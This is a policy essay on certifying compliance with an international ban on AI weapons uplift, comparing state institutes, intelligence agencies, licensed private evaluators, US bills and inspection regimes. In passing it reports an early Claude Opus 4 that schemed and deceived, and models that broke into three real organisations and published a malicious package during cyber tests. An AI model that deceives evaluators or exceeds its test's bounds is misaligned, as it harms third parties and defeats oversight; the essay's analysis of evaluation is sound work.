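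In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in the US. Its first members included the Defense Department, the NSA, Homeland Security, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. The Energy Department matters most for nuclear questions because it controls the secrets of weapon design, and its laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore design American warheads. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers allow it to arrange tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, but it needs those laboratories to interpret the answers. CAISI also works directly with the NSA. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that go beyond their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

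Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with Dstl as a worrying sign of a turn towards using AI in defence and national security. She warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

Her main worry is the armed forces' own use of AI, which a weapons-uplift ban might not cover. AISI's turn to security mostly helps with the ban's narrower purpose, because its staff now concentrate on the dangers the ban addresses. But part of her argument also applies to certificates, because a tester whose closest partner hopes to deploy a model has a reason to pass it.

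### Building a test with a secret answer key

Suppose Norland has nuclear weapons and wants to know whether a model would help someone else to build one. It could proceed like this.

1. Weapons scientists divide the path to a bomb into steps and pick those where ignorance usually stops people. The list is itself a secret, because it would show a would-be bomb maker where to concentrate.

2. The scientists write questions about those steps. A well-aimed question can give away part of its answer, so they write two sets. Anyone at Norland's institute can use the open set, which tests similar skills in civilian subjects such as reactor physics. Only staff with clearances see the secret set.

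3. For each secret question, they write an answer key from the records of Norland's own weapons programme. The key lists the details that would count as real help and the errors that would make an answer useless.

4. The testers run the model inside a secure site. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret whoever produces it, so in the US a correct answer could be a state secret from the moment the model generates it. The computer can't send its logs back to the developer.

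5. Cleared experts grade the answers, mixed with answers by people so that the graders don't know which are the model's. This measures capability. An uplift test also needs human volunteers, and Norland can't recruit them from the public, because a successful session would teach them something about making a bomb. Vetted physics graduates with no weapons experience are probably the best substitute, although they don't much resemble a terrorist.

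6. Norland turns the result into something it can release, such as a verdict, a range of scores and a list of topics for the developer to block. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads, took this last step with Anthropic in 2025. It gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations.

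A biological test relies less on formal secrecy. The US gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and much of the relevant science is in journals. The sensitive part is knowing which published methods work, in what order, and what usually goes wrong. Testers can check some of the answer key in a laboratory with a harmless microbe, and foreign scientists could repeat the work. A biological result should therefore be easier to defend abroad than a nuclear one.

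### Why a rival would doubt the certificate

Another government would see only the output of the final step. In a comparable case in December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They didn't say which cryptography, but concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Withholding that detail is sensible, because naming a weak cipher would help attackers, but it means a foreign bank has only the agencies' word to rely on.

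How far that word should reassure a rival depends on how often the agency would sign for a model that breaks the ban. Let *p* be the rival's estimate, before it sees a certificate, that the model breaks the ban. Let *f* be the chance that the agency certifies the model if it does, and *t* the chance that the agency certifies it if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{certificate}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1-p)\,t}$$

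A rival might put the chance of a breach at 20% and expect the agency to certify 95% of compliant models. If the rival thinks the agency would also certify 70% of offending models, a certificate lowers its estimate of a breach only to about 16%. If it thinks the agency would certify 20% of them, the estimate falls to 5%. Better weapons scientists can't help much in the 70% case, because the rival doubts the agency's honesty, not its competence.

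One reason for those doubts is that the agencies want to use the models themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, hopes for access to every model. According to ExecutiveGov, this is partly to speed up the agency's own purchases of AI. By April the NSA was already using Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had fallen out with Anthropic over which uses the company would permit. If a ban covered cyberattacks, the NSA, as certifier, would decide whether other people may have a tool that its own hackers rely on.

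The NSA has faced a similar conflict before. According to press reports, it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because the flaw was useful for spying. Someone then stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to cripple computers in British hospitals. The conflict is much weaker for nuclear weapons, since a government that already has warheads has little use for a chatbot's advice on making them.

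Developers also have reason to be suspicious. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might use its early access to extract concessions from developers. A company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would wonder whether the dispute had influenced an unfavourable verdict from a Pentagon agency.

A rival might also analyse the certificate for the motives behind it, as it would any other intelligence product. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to the UN Security Council, and after the invasion American inspectors found no stockpiles. With an NSA certificate, the United States would again be asking many of the same governments to trust its intelligence about such weapons. The agencies are better placed to check other countries' certificates, since they routinely look for undeclared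 foreign programmes.

### Keeping the secrets and moving the signature

One reply is to give clearances to civilians. Weapons scientists would write the test questions and answer key, while cleared staff at an institute would watch the grading and sign the result. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar, with research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which would also choose them as assessors, so they would reassure an American company more than a Chinese official. Another federation paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, proposes a research centre of this type under the Commerce Department. That centre would be a more convincing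 signatory if it could get the weapons laboratories to share what they know.

Another reply is to publish the method and keep only the questions secret. Norland could disclose the number of questions, who graded the answers, the baseline and the pass mark. Before testing, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. Inspectors whom both sides trust could later confirm that Norland had used those questions. American practice has lately moved toward secrecy. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) notes that soon after an order created the NSA's secret benchmark, reports emerged that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

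Rivals could compare secret tests without revealing any questions to each other. Each would run its own test on the same ten open-weight models, which both can download, and seal its ranking before seeing the other's. If the tests had nothing in common, the chance of identical rankings would be 1 in 3,628,800. But a stronger model tends to do better on any technical test, which makes agreement more likely even between unrelated tests, so the parties should pick models of similar general ability. Agreement would show only that both tests measure the same thing, not that Norland was honest about a model that nobody else can examine.

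Cleared staff also don't help a state that has no nuclear weapons secrets for them to see. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore have no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping them make any. Giving them an answer key detailed enough to grade a model's bomb design would come close to such help. These countries could certify their models on chemistry, biology and hacking, but they would probably have to rely on a nuclear power's assessment for nuclear weapons.

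## The case for licensed private evaluators

Government institutes pay less than AI companies, and weapons laboratories have other work, so a state body may never have enough people to assess every model that a ban covers. Private firms could instead assess the models, while the state licenses the firms, checks their work and acts on bad results. The number of testers could then grow with the number of models, and officials reviewing a verdict would not be defending their own earlier test. The state, as the testers' supervisor, would still sign the certificate that goes to other governments.

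### The American schemes

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make CAISI the licensing body for private evaluators, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain a licensed evaluator to check that they followed their own safety rules and that the rules were good enough. CAISI could revoke a licence if an evaluator lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from evaluators and developers.

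Obernolte's next version, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, is much more detailed. At least every six months, an evaluator would report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft before officials saw it. If new information undermined an earlier pass, the evaluator would have seven days to report the change. Commerce could also order another assessment to check the findings. These rules would do a lot to keep a certificate accurate after it was issued.

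The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons that "is not publicly available", which is roughly uplift measured against internet search. But an evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model that gave real help with a nerve agent could pass if it was valuable enough to medicine. A weapons-uplift ban wouldn't allow that trade-off. Each applicant for a licence would also propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two licensed evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

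Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one of these evaluators, so a smaller company with a dangerous model would be exempt. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Like Gottheimer's bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

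Anthropic then circulated its own draft in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's reporting, the draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

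The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has a 72-hour rule too, but the 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists. If an evaluator determined this on day 3 of a 60-day assessment, it would have to tell the Commerce Department by day 6. Under Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, the evaluator could wait until day 63. Anthropic's draft would also let the government block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

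Two states have already passed laws. Illinois is the first to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires each of these developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework, but need not test what a model can do. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes, which protects secrets but makes the audit harder to re-check.

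California's governor signed two milder laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating expert evaluators, but no developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. A voluntary audit may help a developer mainly in court, because SB 813 makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone sues over harm from a model.

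| Scheme | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from firms that CAISI licenses | Presumably the developer | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask to receive reports |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from firms that Commerce licenses | Presumably the developer, under funding rules that Commerce would write | Commerce and the developer at once; the public gets a redacted copy |
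| Anthropic's draft | The developer, from firms registered with Commerce | The developer, but not by result | Commerce hears of an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with no state licence needed | The developer, but not by result | The developer first; the state and the public get redacted copies |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | The developer, but not by result | SB 813 requires no report on a model; designated evaluators report yearly on their own methods and funding |

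The state laws may not last long in their current form. The June draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's draft would displace some state rules on outside evaluation, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes.

### Why paying "not by result" isn't enough

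In every one of these schemes, the developer picks its evaluator. Several forbid the developer to pay more for a pass, but the evaluator still wants to be rehired the next year. Suppose an evaluator makes $1 million a year in profit from a developer, and has a 90% chance of being rehired if it passes the developer's models and a 30% chance if it fails one. Its fee this year is the same either way, but failing a model costs it $600,000 in expected profit next year.

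The state can outweigh this by re-checking. An evaluator that cares only about money will report honestly if

$$q \times L > \Delta$$

where *q* is the chance that a re-check exposes a false pass, *L* is what the evaluator would then lose, and *Δ* is the profit it gives up by failing its client. If its licence is worth $5 million, *q* has to be above 12%. The other approach is to make *Δ* zero, by taking away the developer's choice of evaluator.

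Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June policy paper behind its draft bill, warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign those with good ratings, particularly when the stakes are high, and that the government or a shared industry fund could pay them. Politico reports that the October draft of the bill allows developers to pay evaluators directly.

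The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether evaluators had stayed independent. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified fell short of the standard, unless the evaluator had spotted the flaw and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives evaluators a strong reason to look hard for flaws. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection makes their work easier to insure, but it means a merely careless evaluator would have little to fear from lawsuits by victims.

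### Firms that work for governments and developers

The market for AI evaluation is small, and many of the best-known names in it have worked for or with both sides.

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic when it was called ARC Evals. In 2023 Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, named it a partner. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. This is better than charging a fee, but a developer can still withdraw access from a tester it dislikes.

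In the same year, the taskforce announced a partnership with Apollo Research, a London group that looks for deception by AI models. Apollo has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, and said it had addressed the problem before release. So private evaluators do sometimes give clients unwelcome verdicts. But Anthropic chose to consult Apollo, and no law required it to publish the advice.

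Faculty, a British AI company, has tested models for AISI and has been a technical partner of OpenAI, helping other businesses use its models. In January 2026 the consultancy Accenture announced that it was buying Faculty. Accenture earns money by installing models from OpenAI and Anthropic for its customers, so Faculty's owner would have reason to want those models to stay on sale. The Illinois law forbids an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't specify whether a reselling business counts.

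SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, matters more for a weapons-uplift ban because it specialises in biology. It helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn on SecureBio's work in their system cards.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cite its work. When Irregular announced $80 million of investment in September 2025, it listed the British government among the users of its method for scoring how hard a software flaw is to exploit. A venture-backed company needs to grow, and AI developers are its most obvious customers.

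Tests run with Irregular led to one of the worst evaluation accidents so far. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and that 15 systems ran it. The explanation was that the tests were misconfigured, which makes the people who set them up more to blame than the models. When a developer and a contractor test together, each has a reason to play down its own share of the blame and to avoid a public quarrel with the other. A licensing body could investigate both. It could also require a check that a test is isolated from the internet before a model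 is given hacking tools.

An evaluator that works for both government and developers isn't necessarily dishonest, and seeing several developers' models usually makes it a better tester. But its government and commercial work can affect each other, which is a problem for a certifier. Suppose a firm earns 20% of its income from Norland's institute and 60% from the three developers whose models the institute asks it to assess. A harsh report to the institute puts at risk three times as much income as the institute provides. If the firm has also advised on a model's safeguards, it would be reviewing its own work.

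### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with a high potential to pollute to get an outside audit every year. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor, which sent its readings to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2013).

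The four economists randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. The regulator's partners, rather than the plant, assigned each auditor at random. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutant at the same place. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

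Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They recorded 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from chimneys, when 59% actually did.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the difference must come from the incentives rather than the auditors' skill or equipment. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because a clean report was no longer easy to get. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

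### What carries over to AI

The old Gujarat system looks a lot like the arrangement in the American schemes, and the experiment is good evidence that a licence and a professional reputation don't stop auditors from pleasing the people who hire them. It also suggests that honest reports change what companies do, even when the rules and penalties stay the same.

This evidence is less useful for choosing a remedy. The economists tested random assignment, central payment and re-checks as a package, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if a legislature adopted only the cheapest part. A state that wanted to rely on this evidence should adopt the whole package.

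The comparison starts to fail with re-checking. Two technicians who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, but measurements of uplift are much noisier. In the example from the first section, 10% of novices complete a step with the internet and 14% with the internet and a model, and the ban allows 5 points. With 100 volunteers in each group, the standard error on the measured uplift is about 4.6 points, so one honest evaluator could easily find no uplift and another 9 points. Getting the standard error down to 1 point would take about 2,100 volunteers in each group. A re-check of an ordinary uplift trial therefore couldn't show that the first evaluator lied. It would be easier to re-check parts of the trial, for example by grading the same answers again or rerunning the same automated questions on the same version of the model.

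The bigger problem is that very few firms can do CBRN testing, and random assignment needs several to choose from. Suppose Norland has four firms that can judge how much a model helps with pathogens, and three of them have worked for the developer in the past two years. A rule against evaluating recent clients would leave only one firm to choose. That firm could charge what it liked, and it would have less reason to fear losing its licence because Norland couldn't do without it.

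Licensing more firms may help less than expected if they rely on the same specialists. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets evaluators subcontract parts of an assessment, since no firm knows everything. The evaluator remains responsible for the whole assessment, and the specialist must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. But if Norland's six licensed evaluators all hire the same biologists, their assessments will not provide independent opinions about biology.

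Pooled payment would also work differently under a treaty. Gujarat's regulator had no obvious reason to favour one factory over another, but Norland's government might badly want its leading AI company to pass, and if it runs the pool, it decides which evaluators get work. Assigning evaluators randomly and in public, by a method that other parties to the ban can check, would reduce that worry. An industry fund would not reduce it if the industry consists of three national companies.

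### Clearances and capacity

Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack clearances and capacity. Even Anthropic's framework supports part of this objection, stating that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

A private evaluator could meet the need for security clearances by hiring cleared staff and working inside a government site. The US has long trusted people outside the civil service with weapons knowledge. Private contractors run the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and their employees hold clearances. But the state can withdraw a clearance, and an evaluator that might lose its access after an unwelcome verdict is not very independent of the state. A foreign government would also gain little from this arrangement, because it could not inspect a cleared contractor's evidence any more than it could inspect the NSA's.

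Each additional firm gives spies or criminals another place to steal a version of a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect these versions in proportion to the damage the versions could do. For the most dangerous models, that probably means testing on the developer's or the government's computers, which would suit a large firm better than a new one.

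Capacity is the stronger objection, and supporters mostly reply that demand will create supply. The FRONTIER Act's main duty would start a year after Commerce licenses the first evaluator able to take on a client, which gives the market some time to grow. Anthropic wants public money for organisations that hope to become evaluators, and says that government testers could eventually supplement or replace private ones. In Britain, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that AISI help set the requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already makes it cheaper to start such a firm.

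One estimate puts the British industry around AISI at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Most AI assurance has nothing to do with weapons, though, and a company that can check whether a hospital's software is reliable may not be able to recognise a workable route to a nerve agent. More demand will fairly quickly produce more people who can test AI for hacking ability, since security companies already train people for similar work. Biologists with the right laboratory experience will take longer to train. For nuclear weapons, a private evaluator would in practice be relying on a state laboratory's judgment when it certified compliance.

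## The case that no state can certify itself

A safety institute, a regulator, a spy agency and a licensed private firm would all depend on the government whose compliance they were certifying. The government funds or licenses them, and it can usually replace people who displease it. Sceptics therefore think a foreign rival has little reason to care which of them signs the certificate.

1. The ban binds Norland, which has to answer for its developers.
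2. The certifier belongs to Norland, which controls its budget, its appointments and the law it works under.
3. If Norland's government is cheating, or has decided not to look too hard at a favourite company, it can get the certificate anyway.
4. A rival therefore expects to receive a certificate whether or not Norland complies, and learns little when it arrives.

This also hurts Norland if it is honest, because a cheating neighbour can send the same certificate. Norland could make the third step harder by protecting the certifier from ministers by law, as nuclear safety rules require for regulators, but a government willing to break a treaty may break that law too.

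The argument is much stronger when the government is complicit in a breach than when a company deceives it. If a company deceives Norland's government, both the government and its rivals want the certifier to find out. Suppose a rival puts the chance of company deceit at 15% and of government complicity at 5%, and thinks the certifier would catch 80% of deceitful companies but never its own government. If the certifier always passes compliant models, a certificate lowers the rival's estimate of a breach from 20% to about 9%. If the two risks are swapped, the estimate falls only to about 17%. So a national certificate can be fairly useful between allies, who mostly worry about each other's companies, and of very little use between the United States and China.

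### Checks that assume the state is lying

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They assume that a government may spend billions of dollars to hide a breach and has physical access to its own chips. Against such an opponent, they think a developer's report of its own test results provides "very little confidence". A certificate from the developer's government differs somewhat from such a report, but it adds little if that government is the one cheating.

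People who make this case want checks that need the other state's participation but not its honesty. For example, a chip could run a model inside a sealed area that accepts only code both sides have approved. The chip would produce a cryptographic hash of the model during the test and another when the model is in use. If the two matched, a foreign inspector would know that the inspected state hadn't tested a harmless model and released a dangerous one. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this was one to four years away, and doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Even if the hashes matched, a weak test could still have missed a dangerous model.

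*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a system in which a state or company would declare its large collections of AI chips and what it used them for. A verifier would check that the declared uses happened and complied with the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses or hidden data centres. The paper gives six ways to do this: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. Most of the technical methods still need a lot of development.

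Both papers leave some work to national bodies. Companies have to declare their chips and models, and their own government can compel them to do so far more easily than a foreign inspector can. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring the government of the country where a breach occurs to report it. If outsiders find the breach first, the government's silence becomes evidence of complicity.

National bodies can also check other countries. American and Soviet inspectors verified each other's compliance with nuclear arms treaties, and CAISI already tests Chinese models that anyone can download. A smaller country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong incentive to catch the other's violations. Beijing would probably consider testing Chinese models a better use of CAISI than certifying American ones.

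The RAND paper covers only rules on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which is a serious limitation for weapons uplift. Those activities include training a leading model, but not letting a dozen people use a copy of it to make a nerve agent. Baker and colleagues think chip taps and on-chip features might detect such small uses, but the other methods probably wouldn't.

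### Certifying the regulator instead of the model

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which a new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Its assessors would check whether a country had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how well governments oversee airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force does something similar for rules against money laundering.

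In one version, each country would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the international assessors wouldn't need to see a developer's training methods or its model. Trager and colleagues call the regulators a "firewall" that keeps those secrets from leaking to rivals. A country without the staff to monitor its own companies could ask the international body to do it. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), once explained the appeal of outside inspection by saying that a sign in a lift is more reassuring if it says a lift inspector checked the lift than if it says the owner of the house did.

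Certified countries would enforce the rule through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. A country might even have to put these restrictions into its own law to get certified. Governments usually need political will to punish a treaty-breaker, but under this rule the penalties would apply by default, and governments would need political will to avoid imposing them. The authors admit that the arrangement could start to break down if a major market left.

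This would expose a weak regulator more reliably than a dishonest government. Assessors could visit Norland's regulator, find it well staffed and read its files, and still miss the one model that ministers had told it to ignore. Spot checks would help. If the assessors picked one of Norland's seven declared models at random on each visit and repeated its tests, they would have a 14% chance of picking a particular model on the first visit and a 46% chance of picking it at least once in four visits. But they would never pick an eighth model that Norland hadn't declared.

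The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so Norland could transfer a problematic model to its defence ministry. Few countries seem likely to refuse goods made with American AI. The Financial Action Task Force has blacklisted North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, but by 2025 no G7 country had appeared on its blacklist or its milder grey list. The threat of lost trade is therefore most convincing against countries with few leading developers.

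### What chemical and nuclear inspectors do with national declarations

Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must set up a National Authority, the office that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The US National Authority is the State Department, and the Commerce Department collects declarations from most of the chemical industry.

A factory that makes 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes and an ingredient of mustard gas, has to report its production to the national government because it makes more than one tonne. The National Authority sends the figures to the OPCW with the country's annual declaration. Because the factory also exceeds 10 tonnes, international inspectors can visit it with as little as 48 hours' notice. They compare its records with the declaration, look over the equipment and check that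 nobody is making a banned weapon there. The National Authority helps arrange the visit, but it doesn't write the inspectors' report.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No country used this power in the convention's first 25 years, so the threat of inspection is weaker in practice than on paper.

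Syria shows why the inspectors matter. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but the OPCW's experts found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times over the following years. Its National Authority could not make the OPCW accept any of these versions as complete.

Nuclear inspections begin with bookkeeping. Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of all its nuclear material. Each plant measures what it has, and the national authority compiles the figures and reports them. The main calculation is

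$$\text{missing material} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 38 kg and ends with 101.5 kg is missing half a kilogram. That may be a measurement error, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. The agency has to make full use of the state's accounts, but it also takes its own measurements, seals containers and installs cameras.

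North Korea's 1992 declaration failed this kind of check. The country said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium at least three times. Without the declaration, the agency would have had no specific claim to disprove.

Iraq's deception was harder to catch. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but its secret weapons programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency then began to consider intelligence from member states but kept its own ability to judge whether it was true.

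In both the chemical and nuclear systems, the national body does the routine work of finding companies, collecting figures and correcting mistakes, and outsiders then check its account. AISI or CAISI could play the same role under a weapons-uplift ban. The chemical system is the closer precedent, because the IAEA's standard agreement doesn't apply to the five recognised nuclear powers, and an AI ban that exempted the strongest countries would leave out most of the leading models.

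Models are also harder to count than plutonium, because copying one removes nothing from the original store. The closest equivalent to counting plutonium is to account for the time chips spend working, which Baker and colleagues recommend. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounts for 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 are far too few to train a leading model, but they would keep more than 400 chips running all month. That could be plenty for a small group using a dangerous model that already exists.

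### When a certificate is still worth having

A state that could lie about its compliance may still find lying too expensive. Suppose Norland expects to gain £2 billion from keeping a banned model, and would lose £10 billion in trade if other countries caught it issuing a false certificate. With a 60% chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is £6 billion, so Norland does better to comply. With a 10% chance, the expected cost is £1 billion, which is less than Norland would gain by keeping the model.

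Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it, so the lowest chance of detection is the one that matters. If foreign inspectors have a 60% chance of spotting a false claim about a declared model but only a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, Norland will build the data centre.

Both papers think that employees could make secrets harder to keep. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers, and interviewing staff in neutral places. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If *n* people know about a breach, and each has an independent chance *r* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

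$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If *r* is 0.5%, the chance of exposure within a year is 76% with 287 people but only 10% with 20. A careful government would keep the group small, which will become easier as AI systems do more of the research.

A state could also make people too frightened to talk. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret germ-weapons programme. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The formula would have predicted exposure within months, so *r* must have been close to zero.

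For a certificate to deter lying, foreign inspectors need a good chance of finding hidden models as well as falsely described ones, and employees need a safe way to report to the inspectors. The certificate has to contain claims that somebody could prove false, such as a complete list of data centres and a hash of each model. "Our developers comply" is too vague to disprove. Other countries must also be willing to impose the penalty, which is doubtful if Norland is a large trading partner. If they are willing, a certificate adds something, because a government caught in a specific signed lie can't easily claim that it misunderstood the rules or that a company acted alone.

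Exposure also has to come early enough. Catching Norland three years later might deter it from lying again, but someone could already have used the model.

### Britain's offer to test for other countries

Having a different state do the testing would also weaken the sceptics' argument. Burnham's November 2026 offer to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries might allow this, but 10 Downing Street gave no terms. AISI might train foreign testers, share results on American models, or test a foreign developer's model for its home government, and only the last would bear much on self-certification.

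Britain had been moving in this direction for months. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In May AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share findings and consider staff exchanges (the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). An October agreement with Canada goes a little further, though it would be a much bigger step for the two governments to recognise each other's verdicts on models. They plan to explore coordinated evaluations and develop compatible standards, so that each can recognise good security practices (The St. Kitts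 Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*).

If AISI tested a Canadian model and published the result, Canada's government couldn't change a failure to a pass. That would be an improvement on a Canadian certificate, and it would also help countries that can't afford a good institute of their own. But the offer would help least between states that deeply distrust each other. Canada's allies mostly worry about whether its companies are telling the truth, so they might have accepted a competent Canadian test anyway.

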